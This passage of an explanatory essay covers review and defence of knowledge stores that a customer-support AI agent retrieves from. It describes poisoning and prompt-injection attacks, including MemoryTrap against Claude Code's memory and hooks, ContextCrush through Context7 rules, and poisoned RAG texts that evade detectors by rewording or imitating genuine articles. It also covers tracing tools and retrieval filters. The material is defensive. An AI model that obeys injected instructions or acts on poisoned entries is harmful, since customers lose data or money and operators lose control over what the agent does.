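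| Validated | It is complete, and a qualified person is confident in it | Use it within the agent's normal permissions |
| Archived | Staff keep it for the record, but ordinary searches don't return it | Nothing |

An advanced search can still return archived articles, so the agent's connector has to use the ordinary search or exclude them explicitly.

KCS also separates articles based on experience from articles about policy, regulation or law. Anyone with an account and the right licence can improve the experience-based articles. Everyone can comment on the others, but only designated people can create or change them. The support company's high-consequence tier is much the same, except that it also includes install commands, which would probably count as experience under KCS.

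The main attraction of letting experts approve articles is speed, because an expert who can approve an article while closing the customer's case avoids a queue. The consortium estimates that support knowledge starts to lose value 30 days after someone discovers an issue, and that many organisations that don't use KCS need 60 to 90 days or more to release an article. It doesn't cite a study for these figures, and it has an interest in the method's success because it offers training and certification.

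### When the agent does the reusing

Under KCS, technicians review articles as they use them to solve cases, correcting or flagging anything wrong, which keeps the review workload low. The consortium advises against reviewing articles that nobody needs. It also warns staff not to use an unvalidated article unless it fits the situation and they trust the solution. That is reasonable advice for a technician, but an agent that finds the same article through a similarity search may follow the article without making those judgments.

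Some KCS organisations publish articles on what the consortium calls a conveyor belt. Once staff have reused an article three times, a five-day timer starts, and the article then becomes public even if nobody has validated it. Anyone in the organisation can stop it during those five days. If the agent's searches counted as reuse, a poisoned entry could start its own timer. With 40 relevant questions a day and a search that returns the entry for half of them, three uses take

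3 / (40 × 0.5) = 0.15 days

or about three and a half hours. The company should therefore count only reuse by people.

Even a customer's report that a solution worked, which KCS accepts as a reason for confidence, can mislead. Suppose a forum post advises switching off payment verification to clear an error message. The error disappears and the customer is pleased, but the shop now accepts fraudulent payments. Experts who ask only whether a solution works will approve that post. The expert model typically fails this way because it was built around colleagues who make mistakes, so it gives staff little reason to ask who would benefit from a change.

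The KCS rule on flagged articles also needs to change for agents. A published article generally stays visible after someone flags it, and staff escalate it only if they think it could actively harm customers. That makes sense for human readers, who can weigh a doubtful article. But when an employee flags a high-consequence entry, the agent should immediately lose permission to act on it. Flags from outsiders should go through the staging area first, or an attacker could disable a correct warning by flagging it.

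### Security staff and the team that runs the agent

A security team is better placed to ask who benefits from a contribution. Its analysts know how attackers use new packages and stolen accounts, and they can write hostile test items to check whether reviewers are paying attention. They can also block a contribution without worrying about a relationship with the supplier. However, they usually don't know whether the company deletes a closed account after 30 days or 90. If they own the whole review, they will either approve false statements that look harmless or send nearly everything to somebody else. They also don't hear from the customers who got an old answer while a correction waited for review.

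The team that runs the agent controls things document reviewers can't change, such as permissions, memory and the search index. The MemoryTrap vulnerability illustrates why that matters. It is the main example in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). The author co-leads the entry on memory and context poisoning in OWASP's list for agentic applications and works at Cisco, whose researchers found the vulnerability.

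The attack began when a developer copied a software project, let Claude Code help with it and approved the installation of some packages it needed. Hostile content from the project then reached the agent's saved memory, its global hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) and, through the memory, its system prompt. It could influence the agent in later sessions and other projects, even after a restart. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, which closed the path Cisco had identified. Subject experts couldn't have made that change, and they might never have seen the hostile content.

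The agent's team has the wrong incentives for approving content. It wants the agent to complete tasks, and every blocked entry means more questions the agent can't answer. In MemoryTrap, the attacker got in through a helpful step, the offer to install missing packages. The team may also regard a wrong help article as the documentation department's problem, since the search worked as intended.

### What a registry operator promises

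An operator of a shared documentation registry can remove a hostile document for every user at once, which no single customer can do. It also sees patterns across submissions, such as one account registering twenty similar libraries. Upstash, which runs Context7, described its checks in *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), two months before the ContextCrush disclosure.

According to Upstash, a detection model scans all documentation and code before storage and blocks anything it flags with high confidence as containing an injection. A reputation score rates the organisation behind a library by its age, followers, contributors and similar signs. Users can report bad libraries, and Upstash says it reviews the reports almost daily and has updated or disabled hundreds of repositories as a result.

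Upstash describes more checks than Shmueli could find at Context Hub, where some team members merged their own changes almost immediately. But Upstash gives no error rates for the scan and doesn't mention anyone reviewing less certain cases. Its description covers only the snippets, but ContextCrush used the Custom Rules field. In Upstash's example, a copy of a library's documentation gets the same benchmark score as the original, 82.2, and only the reputation score distinguishes them.

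Upstash promises much less in its legal terms than in its description of the checks. In *Context7 Platform*, Context7's page in the company's code repository, Upstash states that it "cannot guarantee the accuracy, completeness, or security of all library documentation". It describes the projects as community contributions, asks users to report harmful content and leaves the risk with them. A developer whose agent fetches the documents automatically may never see the notice or the report button.

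Upstash's *Context7 Addendum* (2025), which took effect that August, requires customers to review and verify everything Context7 returns before they use it in production. It states that Upstash isn't responsible for the accuracy or security of community contributions. The project page suggests a standing rule that makes the agent consult Context7 "without me having to explicitly ask". Under that rule, the agent receives documentation that nobody at the company has read, even though the terms require the customer to review all of it.

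The addendum also limits Upstash's liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, or $100 for free use. If a hostile document caused a $50,000 loss, a free user could recover at most $100, assuming a court upheld the limit. Such terms are unsurprising for a free service with thousands of libraries, but they mean that customers can't rely on the operator to cover their losses, however good its checks are.

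Upstash's terms also complicate keeping a reviewed copy. The addendum prohibits extracting documentation in bulk for unauthorised redistribution or commercial use, and Upstash may ask a former customer to delete cached results. It is safer for a company that wants its own copy to take the documents from the original projects, under those projects' licences.

### Suppliers and other contributors

A supplier often knows the answer before anyone else. Tarnpay can sign its manuals, correct them on the day a product changes and accept contractual penalties for mistakes. Upstash uses some of this knowledge by giving library owners a dashboard for choosing which folders Context7 reads and when it refreshes them.

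Contributors can't independently check their own work. Library owners on Context7 can customise the benchmark questions used to score their documentation, so an owner could choose questions that the documentation answers well. And as ContextCrush showed, a library's registered maintainer may be an attacker. Contributors should supply evidence and answer questions, but somebody else has to approve the contribution.

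A supplier's honest claims can also differ from what the customer agreed to. If Tarnpay's manual gives a notice period of 90 days but the support company's signed contract gives 30, the manual may describe Tarnpay's standard terms correctly and still be wrong for the support company.

### Three knowledge stores

The best mix of these candidates depends on what makes a statement true and who can remove a bad one.

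In a company wiki fed by suppliers, the employee who manages the supplier relationship is usually the best judge of whether a contribution is true, because that person has the contract and can call the supplier. A security analyst wouldn't know about a negotiated discount, and the supplier has a reason to leave it out. This arrangement fails, often without anyone noticing, when the employee leaves the company and the supplier's pages remain in the wiki. KCS has a role for this, the knowledge domain expert, who looks after a whole collection of articles. The company could also remove a collection from the agent's live index if it has had no named owner for, say, 30 days.

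In a public documentation registry, review duties fall to different organisations. A library's maintainers know whether its documentation is right. The registry's operator is in the best position to look for hostile submissions, and only the operator can remove one for everybody. The company whose agent reads the document bears most of the loss from a bad one, but it can't make the maintainers or the operator do their checks. It therefore has to repeat at least the check for hostile content on its own copy, even if the operator has already done it well.

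The correct answers are clearer for a government benefits assistant, because laws and regulations determine most of them. Patil, who designed the RAGShield system for such services, cites a US Government Accountability Office count of 89 RAG-based services for citizens at 28 agencies in fiscal year 2025. Patil expects a genuine policy change to appear in several places, such as the regulation, agency guidance and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Staff in the office responsible for the benefit can check a reported change against those sources.

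Software can't replace the policy office here. One of Patil's checks flags a new document when its similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92. He calls this contradiction detection, but the score measures how similar two texts are, not whether they disagree. A genuine rise in an income limit from $15,000 to $15,500 would probably score about the same as a forged one. His list of test materials includes 63 hostile documents and no genuine policy updates, so the perfect false-positive rate is weak evidence of how often the system would delay real changes. The policy office has to decide whether a change is genuine, and quickly, since people may miss out on money while the old limit stands.

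Somebody also has to be responsible for documents that were in the knowledge base before the review began. Patil tested his defence on a store that already contained poisoned passages. No attacks succeeded when up to 2 percent of the store was poisoned, but at 5 percent the attack success rate was 5.7 percent, and it levelled off around 13 percent. The defence had compared the new documents with a corrupted baseline. KCS's advice not to review articles until somebody needs them is therefore unsuitable for the core rules of a benefits programme. The policy office should check those rules before the assistant starts work.

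Patil makes a further argument for keeping records of who signed what. If content checks stop a share *D* of insider attacks and the records identify the insider in a share *P* of the remaining cases, he puts the total defence at

*D* + (1 − *D*)*P*

With *D* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.95. But it treats prevention and investigation as the same thing, and identifying the culprit doesn't undo a wrong answer. A claimant who didn't apply because the assistant gave the wrong limit gains nothing from the extra 5 points. The records are still worth keeping because they help the agency account for the loss.

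Patil also maps his design to 15 controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, including one on supply chains. In his status table, he lists the mapping as designed but not implemented. It could still be a practical starting point, because an agency that has already assigned people to those controls can extend their duties to cover documents.

### Publishing targets and approval

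A reviewer needs good judgement and no reason to hurry. Under the threshold rule from automatic screening, if a poisoned entry does a company 50 times as much harm as a needless hold (ρ = 50), the company should hold any contribution with at least a 2 percent chance of being hostile. Contributions that the software flags at the high threshold have a 9 percent chance, so the company should hold them until a reviewer has checked them.

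A publishing manager with a speed target feels the whole cost of a delay. If another department pays for wrong refunds, he may feel only a tenth of the cost of a hostile entry. His personal ρ is then 5, and his threshold is

1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17 percent

Given what his employer rewards, he would release all 40 flagged contributions without further checks, even if he were careful and honest.

A security analyst can have the opposite problem. If she feels the whole loss from an attack but only a tenth of the cost of delay, her ρ is 500 and her threshold is 0.2 percent. With 4 hostile contributions among 1,800, an unscreened contribution has a 0.22 percent chance of being hostile, which is above her threshold, so she would hold every one.

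KCS practitioners have seen targets damage knowledge bases. *Technique 7.1*, the measurement chapter of the Consortium for Service Innovation's 2026 guide, gives the example of a goal of ten new articles a month. (An older chapter on roles has the same number.) Staff meet the goal in the last few days with articles such as "fixed customer problem". The guide warns that goals on activities will corrupt the knowledge base. The Consortium's *Technique 7.2* reports that organisations have set similar goals for how often staff link to existing articles.

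This evidence comes from member companies' experience, not a controlled comparison, and it concerns writing articles rather than reviewing them. But a target for approvals seems at least as easy to game, because a reviewer can meet it by reading less, and a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. A target for blocked attacks would be no better, since the easiest way to raise the number is to reject more harmless contributions.

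The consortium suggests judging performance by tracking trends in activity without setting targets for them, measuring outcomes against goals, and assessing quality with a checklist. For reviewers, the company could track how many contributions each one handles, how many planted test items they catch and how many harmless contributions they wrongly reject. If the queue is too long, the company should add reviewers. KCS likewise treats a backlog of articles waiting for publication as a sign that the organisation has too few publishers.

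### Who decides what at the support company

The company names an employee as subject owner for each collection, such as billing or a particular supplier's manuals. Reviewers earn the right to approve contributions in a subject, as in KCS, and lose it if they keep missing planted test items. A security analyst judges whether a contribution is hostile. The agent's team runs the pipeline but cannot approve content. The head of customer operations is accountable for the loss. Her budget pays for both wrong refunds and the extra support calls that outdated entries cause, which brings her ρ close to the company's.

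| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Publish an ordinary contribution that nobody and nothing flagged | The publishing program, under rules the head of customer operations has approved |
| Publish a flagged or high-consequence contribution | A reviewer with approval rights for the subject |
| Publish a change to payment details, packages or security contacts | The reviewer and the security analyst, each deciding separately |
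| Block a contribution or hide a live entry | Any reviewer, subject owner, security analyst or engineer on the agent's team, alone and at once |
| Restore a hidden entry | Whoever would have to approve it as a new contribution |
| Override a person's block | The head of customer operations, in writing |
| Change the screening threshold or the risk tiers | The head of customer operations, on the security analyst's proposal |

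It is deliberately easier to block than to publish, and this has a price. Suppose 60 of the 200 high-consequence contributions each week need two approvals, nearly all of them are harmless, and each person wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the number of wrongly blocked contributions is

60 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 6

a week, compared with 3 if one person decided. The company needs a quick way to settle these cases, or staff will start looking for ways around the review.

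The subject owner settles disputes about facts and has to cite a source outside the contribution. The security analyst decides whether something looks like an attack. If the two still disagree about whether to publish, the head of customer operations decides. She can't release text that contains an instruction aimed at the agent, even if everything else in it is true. The contributor has to send a version without the instruction, which goes through the whole review again.

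Suppose the Tarnpay account manager has promised the supplier to publish the new guide by Friday. The subject reviewer has confirmed most of it, but the analyst has blocked the package. The account manager can argue for publication and supply evidence, but he can't approve the guide or override the block, because he wants it published. The head of customer operations could release the undisputed sections that day and leave out the installation instructions. If she overrides the analyst, she records her reason and an expiry date, and the agent may quote the disputed text but not act on it.

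A company with six employees can't fill all these roles. One person could judge both whether a contribution is true and whether it is hostile, though the company would lose an independent second look. An outside firm could run the pipeline. The most important separation to keep is between the person who wants a contribution published and the person who approves it, which requires only two people.

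Disputes also need a deadline, perhaps one working day. If nobody has decided by then, the contribution stays blocked and the agent passes any question about it to the support staff. The head of customer operations pays for those extra calls, so she has a reason to decide.

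## Finding and containing what the review misses

At the rates assumed so far, about 40 poisoned entries a year get into the support company's knowledge store. The screening software doesn't flag 21 of them, and reviewers approve the other 19. A real company wouldn't know these numbers, because a hostile contribution that passes review looks just like the harmless ones. It can estimate them by sending imitation attacks through its own review and counting how many pass.

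### Planted tests

The company can also use the planted items that keep reviewers alert to measure what the review misses, if those items go through every step from the upload form to the publishing program. Someone outside the review team writes them to cover every kind of attack the company expects.

To keep test contributions out of the live index, the publishing program has a private list of them. When a test arrives with an approval, the program records a miss and does not publish it. The list needs contribution numbers as well as hashes, because a reviewer who corrects a single comma changes the hash. In case a test is published anyway, any package it names should be an empty one that the company owns, and a nightly job should search the live index for the test texts. The company should also warn any supplier named in a test, because a reviewer might phone the supplier to check the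 contribution, and the supplier could mistake the test for a real incident.

Suppose the review stops all of the first 60 tests. If the true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *m*)^60. The highest miss rate still compatible with it at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *m*)^60 = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

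Even if the review misses nothing in 60 tests, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5 percent, which would let in about 10 of the 208 hostile contributions that reach the ordinary tiers in a year. With one miss in 60, the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent. The company would need 299 tests without a miss to bring this upper limit down to 1 percent.

The company should count misses separately for each tier, since the tiers get different checks. This makes each sample smaller. If the company spreads the 60 tests evenly over three tiers and the review catches all 20 in one tier, the miss rate there could still be as high as 14 percent. Sixty tests are enough to expose a weak review, though. The review in the running example misses 19 percent of hostile contributions in the ordinary tiers, so 60 tests there would find about 11 misses.

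Twenty copies of one template with different product names are closer to one test than to 20. The limit also applies only to attacks that resemble the tests. If all 60 tests contained injected commands and half the real attacks are false statements, the review could catch all 60 and still miss every false statement, so the overall miss rate could be as high as 52 percent.

### Other measures worth tracking

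The company can calculate four more measures from its ordinary records.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median and worst review delay | Time from arrival to publication in each tier, including contributions that are still waiting | A median of four hours can hide a manual that has waited three weeks |
| Share of flags upheld | Flagged contributions that reviewers reject, divided by all flags they decide | A fall can mean fewer attacks, a worse detector or reviewers who approve out of habit |
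| Reversals | Approvals and rejections that somebody later overturns, divided by all decisions | A low number can mean that nobody looked again |
| Index with no recorded approval | Live passages whose hash matches no approval, divided by all live passages | A small share can be one whole source that bypasses review |

At the high threshold, reviewers who make no mistakes should uphold about 9 percent of flags. When the share drops, planted tests can help identify the cause. If reviewers still catch the tests, the reviewers probably aren't causing the drop.

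The reversal rate is useful only if a second person reviews a random sample of contributions without seeing the first decision. The share of passages with no recorded approval should be zero. If 300 out of 100,000 passages have none, that is only 0.3 percent, but they may all come from a connector that somebody added last month.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose a customer complains that the agent told her she had 90 days to reopen a closed account, but the company deletes accounts after 30 days and her data is gone. Somebody should confirm that the answer was wrong before tracing it, because tracing tools look for whatever supports the reported answer, whether or not it is wrong. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong and get a true entry removed. Research on tracing generally assumes honest reports.

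Next, staff need a record of what the agent read. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) proposes a system that logs the identifiers of the retrieved passages, the exact text that went into the prompt, the full prompt and the answer. With such a log, a person can often find the source of a bad answer by reading five passages. Without it, staff have to repeat the search, and the index may have changed since the agent used it.

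Software helps when there are many complaints. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tracer called RAGForensics that works from the question and the wrong answer:

1. The search returns the five passages closest to the question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage pushes the reader towards the reported answer, ignoring whether that answer is true.
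3. The program sets aside the passages that do and searches again, until it has found five that don't.

The repeated search matters because lower-ranked planted texts move up when others are removed from the results. Zhang and colleagues tested the tracer on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three document collections. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of passages correctly, missing at most 3.2 percent of planted texts and wrongly flagging at most 2.7 percent of harmless ones. When attackers added the correct answer to their texts as a disguise, accuracy was at least 96.4 percent.

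Much the same team later tested RAGForensics on nine attacks in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) and found a serious weakness against four of them, which made the attacked system refuse to answer. In two collections, RAGForensics missed 54 to 87 percent of the texts behind those four attacks, apparently because instructions in the texts misled the model judging them. After the researchers removed every text RAGForensics had found, the four attacks still succeeded 55 to 97 percent of the time across five collections.

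Their new tracer, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a model's verdict on each passage. It measures how similar a passage is to the question, how well the passage lets a model predict the question, and how likely a model is to give the wrong answer after reading it. It then puts the results on a common scale, averages them and splits the passages into two clusters by score. RAGOrigin missed at most 1 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of the harmless ones. Removing the texts it flagged cut every attack's success rate to 1 percent or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

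However, splitting passages into two clusters always produces a more suspicious one, even when no attack caused the model's mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the traced texts and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is risky for a support company because the model has little information about the company's policies. A wrong answer that persists may equally mean that the tracer missed an entry, as RAGForensics did with the refusal attacks.

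Both tracers identify whole passages, which may also contain good advice. Cui and Liu's program, RAGCharacter, tries to find the words that caused the wrong answer. It hides one passage at a time from the logged prompt and runs the model again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. It then repeats this with sentences and phrases inside the passage. Cui and Liu score it with F1, which is 1 when the marked characters match the planted ones exactly. Averages for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO.

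These scores probably overstate how well the method works. It finds the span it submits for scoring mainly by searching for the wrong answer's words, which works well for a name or a date, but a support agent usually rewords what it reads. If staff cut a false sentence out of an otherwise useful entry, the shortened text needs its own approval.

The same experiments show why complaints about wrong answers aren't enough to find what the review missed. GPT-5-mini rarely repeated the planted claims, but it declined to answer 88 to 97 percent of the attacked questions. The company should therefore also investigate subjects on which its agent suddenly stops answering questions.

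### Withdrawing the entry and its copies

As soon as tracing points to an entry, an authorised employee hides it from the live index and keeps a copy as evidence where the agent can't read it. Other copies take longer to find. The agent's software may store ready-made answers to common questions, including some based on the entry, and the agent may have quoted the entry in an old ticket that it can search. The agent may also have saved the entry's claim in its memory or in a file such as CLAUDE.md.

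If the software stores the hashes of the source entries with every such copy, one search finds all the copies of an entry. Otherwise, staff have to check everything the agent wrote in sessions where the log shows the entry. They should hide the entry before clearing caches, or the caches will refill from it. Then someone asks the original question in several wordings to see whether the false answer is gone.

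Staff next look up everything else from the contributor's account, signing key or web domain, along with close copies from other accounts. The agent may not act on the high-consequence entries until someone has reread them. It's too early to ban anyone, because the contributor may be honest, like Tarnpay's contractor, or the victim of a stolen account. If a reviewer approved the original entry, a colleague should recheck that reviewer's other decisions from the same day.

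The log also shows which customers were affected. In the opening estimate, a bad entry that stayed for 30 days would leave 600 answers to check, about 300 of which would have followed the entry. To find those 300, software can rerun each logged prompt without the entry and compare the new answer with the original. The sorting is only rough, because a model can word its answer differently each time.

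The company should first contact the people it can still help. A customer who closed an account 20 days ago, expecting to have 90 days to recover the data, can still get it back. Staff should then reverse refunds and changed settings, starting with the most harmful. This is possible only if the log goes back further than the entry. Since full prompts contain customers' private messages, the company could keep entry hashes and ticket numbers for a year and delete the prompts sooner.

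When a detector improves, the company should run it on old entries too, although the resulting flags can overwhelm reviewers. At 2,000 contributions a week, the store gains about 100,000 entries a year if the company accepts nearly all of them. A detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of those raises 2,000 false flags, which would take a reviewer who clears 50 a day 40 working days to check. If it also finds half of the 40 poisoned entries, only about one flag in 100 is correct. Reviewers should start with the entries that the agent uses most and those on high-consequence subjects.

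### Checks at retrieval

A check between the search and the model can keep a poisoned entry out of an answer even before anyone notices the entry. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three layers of such checks.

The clustering layer uses a different embedding model to convert the 50 passages that the search returned into vectors. It sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest, on the theory that planted texts tend to fall outside it.

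The overlap layer compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage, because PoisonedRAG's texts begin with a copy of the question. One of its measures is the share of tokens the two have in common:

*J* = |*Q* ∩ *D*| / |*Q* ∪ *D*|

*Q* is the set of tokens in the question, and *D* is the set of tokens in the passage's opening. The layer drops the passage if *J* exceeds 0.8.

In the consistency layer, a language model answers the question from its own knowledge, then compares each passage with that answer. It drops a passage only if the two clearly conflict and the passage shows no sign of being a genuine update. If the model is unsure, it keeps the passage. By default, this layer runs only when the other two layers disagree.

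Bin Munir and colleagues tested the default system with five planted texts for each of 100 questions per collection.

| Collection | Attack success without TRIS (%) | Attack success with TRIS (%) | Correct answers, no attack (%) | Correct answers under attack, without TRIS (%) | Correct answers under attack, with TRIS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 67 | 3 | 76 | 33 | 74 |
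| HotpotQA | 87 | 14 | 74 | 13 | 58 |
| MS-MARCO | 64 | 4 | 82 | 32 | 76 |

On Natural Questions, the overlap layer alone reduced the attack success rate to 4 percent, so most of the improvement came from spotting the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym had warned that this makes defences look better than they are.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the design and rewords the question. The search still returned nearly all the planted texts, and the overlap layer caught almost none of them. Attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 45 percent of the time with no defence and 32 percent with the clustering and overlap layers. When the consistency layer also checked every question, the rate fell to 15 percent, and correct answers rose from 43 to 61 percent.

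Running the consistency layer on every question added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer, while the other two layers together added about 0.35 seconds. A customer might accept that wait before a large refund but not for directions to a menu. The researchers haven't tested attackers who also know which embedding model the clustering layer uses or what the thresholds are.

The consistency layer is less useful for company policies, because the model has no knowledge of its own to compare them with. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the layer dropped none of the passages, so it at least spares legitimate updates. Even when the model does have relevant knowledge, a text like CorruptRAG's might get through by presenting its false claim as the latest correction. Most of the attacks that still worked on HotpotQA got past all three layers with passages that imitated a genuine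 article and changed only the answer.

The support company would also need to retrieve more passages. When the search returned only five, the clusters were unreliable and attacks succeeded at least 85 percent of the time, compared with 3 or 4 percent when it returned ten or more.

TRIS works better as a backup to review than as a replacement for it. It leaves the poisoned entry in the store, so it has to catch that entry again each time a customer asks a question that retrieves it. It can also help reviewers by reporting which entries it keeps dropping.

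Researchers have paid much more attention to such later checks than to protecting the knowledge base itself. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify 42 of 64 attack papers as work on poisoning knowledge before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defence papers as mainly about protecting the knowledge base. The exact ratio depends on their choice of papers, most of which they selected from 552 eligible works. Still, the imbalance helps explain why companies have so little evidence on reviewing contributions before publication.

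### Limiting what the agent may do instead

A security engineer could object that most of this effort should go into restricting the agent's permissions instead. Screening always misses something, and even a screen that catches the attack in all 60 tests could still miss 5 percent of attacks. Attackers can also keep rewording their texts until one passes. Rewording doesn't get around permissions, because ordinary software enforces them without reading the text. Permissions also apply when an attack arrives in the customer's current message or a live web page, which can't be held in a staging area.

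Limiting what the agent can do can also be cheaper than adding reviewers. Suppose a poisoned entry can cost $50,000 because the agent may send refunds to any bank account. Hiring another reviewer might halve the number of such entries. If the agent could refund only the card the customer paid with, inserting a false bank account would gain the attacker almost nothing, however many entries got through. An engineer can set that rule once, while reviewers cost money every week and delay legitimate updates. In the ContextCrush demonstration, an assistant without permission to read password files or delete anything could have obeyed the hostile rules and done little damage.

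The objection is largely right about injected commands that lead to actions. The support company should set these limits before it hires more reviewers. But a person must then approve every refund outside the rule, and that person may consult the same poisoned entry.

But limits on actions don't stop a false fact from misleading the person who reads the answer. The agent that promised 90 days used no special permission to answer the question, and the customer lost her data because she believed the answer. A shop owner who reads that switching off payment verification will clear an error can switch it off herself from her own account. The company can't take away the agent's permission to answer questions without giving up the agent.

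The company can restrict where some answers come from. The agent could read deletion periods and prices from a database that only employees can change, and ignore what outside documents say about them. A false forum post about the 90 days would then have no effect. This works for facts the company has already written down, but much of the value of outside contributions is in things it doesn't know yet, such as a customer's workaround for a rare fault. The company still needs somebody to test that kind of advice before the agent repeats it.
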